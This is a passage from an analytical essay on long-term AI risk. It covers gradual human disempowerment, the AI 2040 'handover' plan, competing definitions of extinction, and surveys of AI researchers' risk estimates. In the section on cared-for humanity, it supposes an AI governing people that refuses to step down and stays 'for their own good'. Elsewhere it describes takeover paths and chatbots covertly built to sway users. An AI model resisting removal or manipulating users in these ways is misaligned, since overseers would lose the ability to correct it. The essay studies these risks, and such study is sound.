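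Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get land, energy and food because AI-run businesses can pay more for them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. But in the example, people become poor only if the payments stop, so moving from relative to absolute disempowerment requires a further political failure, which is easier to imagine over several generations than over one election.

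### Why aligned AI might not prevent it

Gradual disempowerment comes from the combined effect of millions of jobs done by AI. It can happen without misaligned AI, because an AI accountant that lowers its employer's wage bill and an AI official that processes claims faster are both doing what people asked. There is no equivalent of Reeves or Aum Shinrikyo for police to arrest, and historians might disagree by decades about when it happened.

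An honest AI adviser that serves only its own client could recommend dropping human oversight, which weakens the reply that aligned AI would warn people about gradually losing control and tell them how to avoid it. Suppose two rival firms each earn $10 million when both have humans review their AI's decisions. If only one drops the review, it earns $15 million and its rival earns $2 million. If both drop it, the extra mistakes reduce each firm's earnings to $8 million. Each firm earns more by dropping the review, whatever the other does, so such an adviser would recommend it to both. If both followed that advice, each would earn $2 million less than if both had kept the review.

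A rule that bound both firms would solve this, and a good adviser would recommend one. AI could also help rivals negotiate such rules and check that everyone was following them. Aligned AI would make the problem easier, but people would still have to agree on the rules and enforce them. This is harder between countries than between firms, as Vinge argued.

Another reply is that people would own the AI. Even if wages fell to nothing, profits would go to human shareholders, who could tell their companies what to do. If most people held shares, this would protect them better than government payments, because property rights are harder to withdraw. If a few people held nearly all the shares, everyone else would lose power to them, but humans would still be in charge, so the era would not be post-human.

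Ownership protects people only while owners can direct what they own. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to supervise closely, and they mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, but they can understand a manager's report and hire another manager. If they needed one AI system to explain the decisions of another, and a third to suggest a replacement, their ownership might become little more than a right to receive money.

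Kulveit and colleagues argue convincingly that aligning individual systems is not sufficient, but they have not shown that disempowerment is likely. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, but the situation is less hopeless than that sounds, because the process would be slow enough to measure. They suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws are becoming. In the example, the fall in the wage share of revenue from 60% to 10% would appear in public accounts years before the government could do without its citizens.

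### How misuse and dependence help each other

Misuse could speed up gradual disempowerment. After a terrorist attack, a frightened government might give AI systems control of policing in months rather than decades. An AI company might also misuse its chatbots by secretly designing them to turn users against regulation. Ordinary lobbying against regulation would not be misuse, even if it had the same result.

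Dependence on AI would also make misuse easier. In Forethought's example, Reeves had to replace his human researchers and relied on an army that already used AI. In a country that had gradually automated its offices and barracks to save money, nobody would be left to refuse his orders, and he would not have had to arrange this himself. A hacker who took over every minister's AI adviser would also gain much more if the ministers no longer had human staff to consult.

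Gradual automation could also change what happens after an attack with a pathogen that kills everyone. In 2026 such an attack would leave no successor, because AI still needs human technicians. If firms automated the technicians' jobs one by one, purely to cut costs, they would eventually build a machine economy that could run without people. The same attack would then begin a post-human era. The fourth premise of the misuse argument, that something capable will be left to succeed humanity, may therefore become true through the ordinary decisions that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

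### What people would lose

The word "disempowerment" covers several losses, and some of them can happen while people's lives improve. The philosopher Adam Bales set out three in 2024, which Chin and colleagues summarise:

- domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people;
- incapacitation, in which AI systems undermine people's power to get the things they want;
- disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

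Power over others is different from power to achieve one's own ends. A jailer has power over a prisoner. A healthy person with savings has the power to travel, study or start a business, and need not have power over anybody. In the tax example, no AI system dominates anyone, and the average citizen can buy more than before. But citizens have lost much of their power to change what their government does. If AI systems come to make most of the government's decisions, citizens will be disenfranchised even though they can still achieve many of their own ends.

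Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. Passengers on a plane don't steer it, but they chose the destination, and they have lost something more important if the plane can take them somewhere else. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant. A minister may control a department while the citizens it serves do not.

For someone to be in control, Chin and colleagues require four things, and a parliament in a heavily automated state could lose them one at a time. Suppose it votes for clean rivers:

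- It must be able to set goals and change them. The vote shows that it still can.
- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If AI systems supply all the measurements, the parliament may not find out that the rivers are still dirty.
- It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety". A few hundred members could not keep up with AI-run factories that changed their chemicals every day.
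- The parts of the system must pursue compatible goals. An agency that AI ran to maximise output might allow pollution that the parliament had forbidden.

The parliament could keep passing laws for years after it lost the last three. An observer who looked only at elections and votes would think humans were still governing.

Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without AI gaining it. The parliament might fail because thousands of AI systems, each doing a small job, had made the economy too complicated for anyone to direct. This could still be a post-human era, because the combined decisions of AI systems could determine what happens on Earth even if none of them planned the result or ruled over anybody. Human decisions warmed the Earth's climate in a similar way, without anyone choosing to warm it.

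### Plan A in *AI 2040*

Some people would prefer to give power to AI openly and on good terms, after taking time to make it trustworthy. The best-known plan that ends this way is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in July 2026. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A, the plan in *AI 2040*, is what they think should happen instead.

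In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, so other countries can see what is happening, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The two sides also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent modelled on the nuclear one but aimed at AI computing power. The authors stress that the plan is a recommendation, not their best guess about the future, but they do predict that it would have the effects they describe.

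Proponents of Plan A argue that the alternatives are worse. They expect companies to build AI that surpasses humans within one to ten years, and do not think people would keep effective control of it if the race continued. Even if a company succeeded in aligning its systems, a tiny group of people would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. Plan A is meant to avoid both dangers by allowing more time for alignment research and making sure that no single group is far ahead.

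Critics call the plan's final step "handover". In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors wrote that by the time of the epilogue "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". The author thinks that the systems might by then be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems, and that using them to do so would be right. But the author conceded that such competence may be very hard to achieve and would not necessarily come by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

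People would probably hand safety research to AI systems before handing over the world. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that this would happen by default once the systems were aligned and could automate both AI development and the continuing technical work on safety. The roadmap assumes much less time than Plan A allows, but the difficulty it raises applies to any such plan. If AI systems do the research on which people base their trust in later systems, a mistake in judging the first systems to be aligned could carry through to the decision to hand over the world.

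Even before any handover, Plan A would also bring about much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, compared with nearly half today. The plan is meant to keep everything reversible during the delay. But for about five years before 2040, people would have to keep their governments responsive without the power to withhold their labour. The plan would be more likely to work if people secured strong legal rights and a share in the ownership of AI while most of them still had jobs.

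In its announcement, the AI Futures Project called Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". Replying to a reader who wanted a complete ban on new models, one of the plan's authors said that Plan S, which involves a longer delay, "might even be better than Plan A". Another reader suggested using the extra time to make people more intelligent, so that wiser humans could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. The author doubted that this could reach most people even within sixty years, and worried that a few brilliant children might build superintelligence faster.

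### Teslo, Torres and the case against a handover

The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) finds even the hopeful plans disturbing. In *Handing over humanity*, she describes an employee of a leading AI company who casually told her that a superintelligence would permanently rule humanity. He did not prefer this but thought it better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, how people would still be useful to one another, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to the arrangement.

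She also asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. Passing every test would show only how it behaved while people could still correct it. According to EconoTimes, her essay also argues that nobody could be sure the AI's goals would stay aligned with human interests after the handover, and that a permanent transfer would prevent later generations from making their own choices.

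The objection about later generations is the hardest to answer, because it applies even if the AI stays kind forever. Parents make many choices their children cannot undo, such as where the children are born, but those children normally grow up to have as much say in public life as their parents had. After a handover, no later generation would have that say.

Torres objects to plans for disempowering humanity as well as plans for replacing it, and responds to both in the October 2026 essay on Musk's post. The essay opens with a remark by Sam Altman, who said that if he were not involved in AI, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. If Torres is right that posthumans would soon let ordinary humans die out, a handover would only delay replacement. But that argument assumes that the successors would not care about humans, and *AI 2040* proposes delaying the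 handover until AI does. The disagreement is over whether anyone could make AI care and be sure that it would go on caring, which Teslo also worries about.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes the idea of a handover but thinks its opponents have nothing better to offer if superintelligence is coming. As far as he can tell, every alternative is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, Teslo's essay is a stronger argument against building it than against Plan A, since Plan A proposes an improvement on a race that it predicts will happen anyway.

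The idea seems to be much more popular among people who work on AI than among the public. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. This is a personal estimate, not a survey result, and Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports a handover, but Williams thinks that Amodei's earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise.

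Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that people in the AI industry hope for. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that respondents did not find these supposed utopias desirable. People may dislike an idea because it is unfamiliar, and some would probably change their minds if the alternative were extinction. But anyone whose plan depends on people's willing consent can't put off dealing with their dislike.

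### Whether a cared-for humanity is already in a post-human era

People could be healthy, rich and safe in a post-human era, because an era is post-human when people no longer decide what happens. Scott Alexander, the author of the blog Astral Codex Ten, has defended handing control to a godlike AI once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned. Teslo quotes the instruction he suggests giving it, "please arrange the world as you see fit". If the AI could refuse any later request to change course, the post-human era would begin on the day it received that instruction, even if everyone was delighted with the results.

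The harder case is an AI that governs but would step down if people asked. People would then be like a board of directors that never meets but could still dismiss the chief executive. As long as the AI would reliably obey, humans would have final authority, and the era would not yet be post-human. But their control would depend entirely on the AI's character, since they could not force it to leave. If it ever decided they were making a mistake and stayed on for their own good, they would discover that they had already lost control, perhaps long before.

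People could also lose the ability to take power back even if the AI remained willing to return it. A comment on the LessWrong post *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that keeping human institutions in place is necessary to preserve that ability but probably not sufficient, because they would atrophy. A court that had not decided a real case for forty years would have judges with no experience and no older colleagues to learn from. A country could guard against this by always having humans run a few towns, courts and hospitals, even if they did it worse than AI. However, some patients would die in those hospitals who would have lived in one run by AI.

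Gradual disempowerment and Plan A could therefore lead to very similar worlds, in which people live comfortably and machines govern. The machines would differ, however, because under Plan A people would spend a decade trying to choose systems that cared about them, while gradual disempowerment would favor the systems that made the most money or gave their country an advantage. Any care for humans would then survive only if it did not reduce either.

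### Whether a flourishing AI civilisation would be a good outcome

Successionists would object that this places too much weight on human control, because AI systems might run a better world than we do. An essay in Forethought's newsletter makes part of this case. Its author is very worried that AI might make the moral beliefs of twenty-first-century humans permanent, and argues that if people hand over control to AI, they should choose systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these differ greatly from current practice.

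The history of ethics gives this argument some support. If people in 1700 had been able to build obedient machines and make their own values permanent, slavery might never have ended. It would be surprising if our generation were the first with no serious moral errors left. Systems that never changed their values would preserve our errors, and so might humans who stayed in charge forever.

An AI that can revise its ethical views could come to care less about humans. Fixed values would protect people more reliably, but they would also preserve more mistakes. One compromise is to fix only a few protections, such as a guaranteed share of resources and a right to live without interference, and leave the AI free to reconsider everything else. Those protections might also be mistaken, but they would use very little of what a vast civilisation has, as would the small human reserve that Shiller's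 argument overlooks.

The objection gives little reason to welcome gradual disempowerment either. The newsletter essay also expresses concern about amoral, profit-maximising AI systems taking control of most of the world's resources, and competition between firms and states might produce such systems. If none of them were conscious, their civilisation could be enormous and busy but contain nothing that mattered morally. Someone who hopes for a flourishing AI civilisation therefore has almost as much reason to resist the gradual process as someone who wants humans to stay in charge, and both would want people to keep enough control to choose what comes next.

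## Whether being succeeded counts as extinction

People who live comfortably under an AI government are not extinct. If the last of them died of old age and the machines carried on, most people would say humanity had gone extinct. Some philosophers would disagree, because they count humanity's successors as part of humanity. This matters in practice because journalists and politicians quote estimates of "extinction risk" from people who may mean different things by the term.

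Four versions of the year 2300 bring out the differences:

- On the empty planet, an engineered pathogen has killed everyone and the machines have since stopped.
- In the AI civilisation, the last human has died, and AI systems run a rich, peaceful and inventive society that has begun to settle other planets.
- In the upload civilisation, most people became software and the last person who refused has died. The uploads' society is as rich and peaceful as the AI civilisation.
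- On the reserve, a few thousand people live in good health on an island. The same AI civilisation surrounds them, and they can never regain any say in what happens beyond the shore.

### Bostrom on lost potential

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. AI systems and uploads would be intelligent and come from Earth, so replacing every human with them would not automatically be an existential catastrophe under this definition.

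He sorted the catastrophes by what they would do to humanity's chance of a posthuman future:

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate.
- In a crunch, people survive but can never become posthuman.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses nearly everything we value.

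Some of Bostrom's examples involve misuse. One of his bangs is the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, and one of his shrieks is a takeover by an uploaded person who improves their own mind faster than anyone else can. That person would start a post-human era by seizing power, and Bostrom would call the result an existential catastrophe even though intelligent life would continue.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom restated the idea in terms of technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Humanity could lose its future by dying out before that point, by never reaching it, by reaching it in a badly flawed form, or by reaching it in good shape and ruining its prospects later.

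If people gave up all further technology and lived happily for another hundred million years, this would be an existential catastrophe under the 2013 definition, because they would never reach technological maturity. Torres, who uses Bostrom's work mainly to criticise it, quotes him in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023) as writing that permanently ruling out "transformative change of human biological nature" might itself be such a catastrophe. A permanent version of the treaty that Annas and colleagues proposed could therefore contribute to an existential catastrophe, although they meant it to preserve the human species.

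Bostrom's 2013 definition also refers to *desirable* development, so applying it requires first deciding what would be good. If the AI civilisation is a good one, the future keeps nearly all of its value by Bostrom's standard. The same is true if a few thousand people survive on an island reserve, because they make almost no difference to the potential of a civilisation spread over many planets. The definition suits Bostrom's purpose, which was to compare how much value different futures contain, but it is a poor guide to whether people will survive.

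The clearest loss is the case where humans die out and nothing succeeds them. Even then, Bostrom allowed that another intelligent species might evolve in the billion years or so before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, though he thought this far from certain.

### Torres on terminal and final extinction

Torres instead defines extinction in terms of the species. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, and final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. Being replaced by the AI civilisation or the upload civilisation would therefore be a terminal extinction but not a final one.

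A successor does not have to be appealing to count as one. If a misaligned AI killed everyone and spent the rest of time making paperclips, this would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI would have succeeded us. Torres adds normative extinction for people who care what the successors are like, meaning that successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

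Writers have not settled on terms for the different kinds of extinction. A comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* uses "terminal extinction" for cases in which the population falls to zero forever and we leave no successors. Torres called this "final extinction" in 2023. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many different ways, without clear agreement. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, use "human" for our species and also for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Two people could therefore both oppose human extinction but disagree about whether an AI civilisation succeeding us would be good.

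Torres thinks something like this happened in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the signatories. According to Torres, the main push for such statements comes from people who want to avoid final and normative extinction but don't ultimately mind whether *Homo sapiens* survives.

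This is a fair warning about the word, but it is less convincing as an account of what the signatories want. Torres quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that keeping humanity forever as it is now might squander its potential. That supports letting people change, but it does not imply that those who decline to change should die out. The two camps would also oppose most of the same events. Someone who cares only about good successors has strong reason to stop an AI that would kill everyone and make paperclips, and would disagree with Torres only if the successors seemed like good ones.

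### Separating survival, civilisation and control

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), by Seth Baum and colleagues, describes four kinds of path that civilisation might take over its whole future. Civilisation might stay much as it is, suffer a catastrophe, change fundamentally through new technology, or spread beyond the Earth. The path can continue under our descendants or other successors, so it need not end when the last biological human dies. One future can also fit several of these descriptions. The AI civilisation is a technological transformation that has begun to spread into space, and if it started with a massacre, it was also a catastrophe.

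Sienicki and Sienicki, in their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, avoid a single verdict by asking about three things separately:

- Human extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable human civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the course of civilisation, along with every realistic way of getting it back.

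These outcomes can overlap, but each needs its own evidence. Humanity is not yet extinct while a few people survive, even if they can no longer have children. A society that has failed to recover after three centuries might still recover in the fourth, so that failure alone does not make its collapse irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki classify extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They accept that anyone who thinks successors could inherit those prospects would have to revise the classification and define what counts as continuity.

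The table applies each definition to the four versions of 2300. The last row shows which versions would be post-human.

| | Empty planet | AI civilisation | Upload civilisation | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe (Bostrom) | Yes | Not if it is a good civilisation | Not if it is a good civilisation | Not if the AI civilisation is a good one |
| Terminal extinction (Torres) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
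| Final extinction (Torres) | Yes | No | No | No |
| End of civilisation's path (Baum and colleagues) | Yes | No, if AI counts as a successor | No | No |
| Human extinction (Sienicki and Sienicki) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Irreversible collapse (Sienicki and Sienicki) | Yes | Yes, unless AI can continue human civilisation | Depends on whether uploads count as human | Yes, if the islanders could never rebuild |
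| Permanent disempowerment (Sienicki and Sienicki) | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether uploads count as human | Yes |
| Post-human era | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every definition of extinction covers an empty planet, the only one of the four futures that is not post-human. The definitions differ on futures in which humans have a successor. An attack that would cause "human extinction" therefore may or may not start a post-human era, and a post-human era could last for millions of years without humans going extinct.

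The reserve is the least stable of the four. Estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself range from about 150 to about 40,000, so a few thousand islanders might die out without the machines' help. If the AI systems stopped managing the island's births and medicine, the reserve could become the AI civilisation within a few generations. This would make little difference under Bostrom's definition, but for Torres and for Sienicki and Sienicki it would mean that our species had gone extinct.

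### Why extinction would be bad

Philosophers who agree on a definition can still disagree about what makes extinction bad. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes *going* extinct (the process of dying out) from *being* extinct (the state that follows). Nearly everyone thinks that going extinct would be terrible if it involved suffering and early death, but philosophers disagree about whether being extinct would make the outcome any worse.

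In 1984, Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only killing everyone would prevent all future generations from existing.

The last 1% of today's population of about 8.3 billion is 83 million people. Torres cites an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. If those lives count, the loss from killing the last 83 million people also includes 500 trillion future people, about 60,000 times as many as are alive now.

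Torres calls positions "equivalence views" if they hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of dying out. These views give no weight to Sagan's 500 trillion future people, because people who never exist can't suffer from missing out. If an AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last people died in comfort over the next 120 years, an equivalence view would imply that nothing bad had happened.

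An equivalence view can still support great efforts to prevent extinction. Eight billion violent deaths would be the worst catastrophe possible, and the last generation might also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that if people knew humanity was about to end, many of the things they valued would seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for example, would have little reason to keep looking for a treatment that nobody would live to use.

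On further-loss views, being extinct is bad as well. The loss might be of future happiness, as in Parfit's example, or of unfinished projects, works of art, or the only creatures we know of who can act for moral reasons. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable, even though no individual does wrong by staying childless.

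If a further-loss view counts all 500 trillion future lives fully, then reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth as much as saving 500 million people. Torres points out that the philosopher Nick Beckstead applied similar reasoning to health care. Beckstead argued that, other things being equal, saving lives in rich countries matters more than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries can do more to protect the distant future. His conclusion, which many people will take as a reason to reject the premises, counts only against giving future lives enormous weight. A person could regard the end of all music and friendship as a real loss without accepting Beckstead's ranking.

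Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Some believe life contains too much suffering to be worth living, while others want to end the damage people do to the rest of nature. Most of them reject violence. Benatar, the antinatalist philosopher, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children.

### How the three views judge replacement by AI

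On an equivalence view, what matters is whether people suffered, died early or lost their freedom to choose, so the machines' success does not excuse how they came to power. If an attacker's plague killed everyone, the AI civilisation would be as bad an outcome for humanity as the empty planet. If people had freely decided to have no children, neither future would be bad on account of our extinction. Someone who holds this view would strongly oppose a coup or an attack but might not object to Shiller's childless last generation, as long as it was truly willing.

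On further-loss views, the answer depends on the kind of loss. Machines could complete a theory of the universe and preserve every painting in the Louvre. If they were conscious, they could also live happy lives, perhaps far more than the number of human lives the Earth could support. But they could not continue human families, or tell jokes that depend on having a body and being embarrassed by it. The answer therefore also depends largely on whether humanity has value of its own, beyond the welfare of the people in it. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* argues against adding such a value. If that argument is right, enough happy machines could make up for the whole loss.

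If the machines were not conscious, most of this compensation would disappear. Torres asks readers to imagine a world exactly like ours, where people write poetry and go to bars, except that nobody feels anything. Many of the people Torres criticises would call that world worthless, and would consider an unconscious AI civilisation no better than an empty planet. In 2013 Bostrom likewise counted a rich civilisation of unconscious machines as a flawed form of technological maturity, and so as an existential catastrophe.

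A pessimistic pro-extinctionist would reverse the ranking. If the trouble with humanity is that people suffer, then a galaxy of conscious machines could be much worse than eight billion humans, because there would be more minds to suffer. Unconscious machines would be as good as an empty planet. Someone concerned about nature would care less about whether the machines were conscious than about whether they replaced forests with solar panels.

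Torres also uses "pro-extinctionist" for people who want digital successors to replace our species, so the label covers people with opposite hopes. The Palm Springs bomber's ideology favoured an empty planet, which Faggella would regard as a disaster. Faggella's "worthy successor" would add new conscious life to the world, which the bomber opposed.

For the upload civilisation, personal identity matters as much as consciousness. If an upload is the same person as the original, the people who uploaded didn't die, and anyone with an equivalence view can accept the result as long as uploading was voluntary. Torres believes an upload is only a copy, which would mean that everyone who uploaded died when they were scanned.

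### What surveys of AI researchers asked

Surveys have mostly combined these outcomes in one question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as they reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each researcher received one of three wordings at random:

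| What might cause the outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

The averages were much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. The average was 16.2% for the version with no time limit, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and 14.4% for the 100-year version.

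Critics have suggested that worried researchers were more likely to take part. About 15% of those contacted did so, but the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, adds that researchers who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. So the result does not come only from people who already worried about AI. The researchers may still be poor at forecasting such things, and Grace treats their answers as rough estimates.

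The 10% in the table is a reason not to treat these estimates as precise. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave a higher median. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

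The answers depend even more on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the question with no time limit, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. These people had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts or the general public think.

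*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey on policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could favour this because they are worried about extinction, unemployment or cyberattacks, so the result does not show how likely they think extinction is.

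### How blurred terms distort the evidence

People often leave out the disempowerment half of the question when they repeat the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the 14.4% average an "extinction risk", although it warns in the same passage that people use "doom" for extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) introduces a debate about human extinction and in the next sentence gives odds of 10% or 20% for "AI catastrophe".

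In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His figure excludes outcomes in which people survive but lose power, so it is not comparable with the survey medians, although the numbers are similar.

Reporting the combined risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment as the risk of extinction can greatly overstate it. Sienicki and Sienicki separate outcomes that follow a worldwide catastrophe from those that arrive without one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a 20% chance that it would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, which makes 2%. Suppose the researcher also thinks that, if there is no catastrophe, people have a 5% chance of gradually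 losing control for good. That adds 4.5% (5% of the remaining 90%), for a combined risk of 6.5%. If extinction makes up half of the 2%, the researcher's estimate for extinction is 1%, and a headline announcing a 6.5% risk of extinction would be more than six times too high.

The same answer is an even worse guide to the chance of a post-human era. The researcher's 1% for extinction might consist entirely of plagues that leave no working machines behind, and most of the 6.5% would then be for post-human outcomes. But another researcher who expected only plagues could also answer 6.5% and put the chance of a post-human era at zero. A researcher could also think a post-human era much more likely than their answer suggests. Someone who saw an even chance of a happy, voluntary handover, like the one in *AI 2040*, might not call it "severe disempowerment" and would leave it out.

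We also can't use the survey to estimate the danger from misuse. In principle, the general question covers misuse and loss of control, while the narrower one covers only loss of control. Subtracting the narrower answer from the general one should therefore give a rough figure for misuse and any other causes, but the 2023 medians give minus five percentage points. To get a usable figure, researchers would have to ask the same people whether any biological humans would survive, whether capable AI or uploads would remain, whether the surviving humans could still overrule the AI or uploads, and whether somebody had brought this about on purpose.
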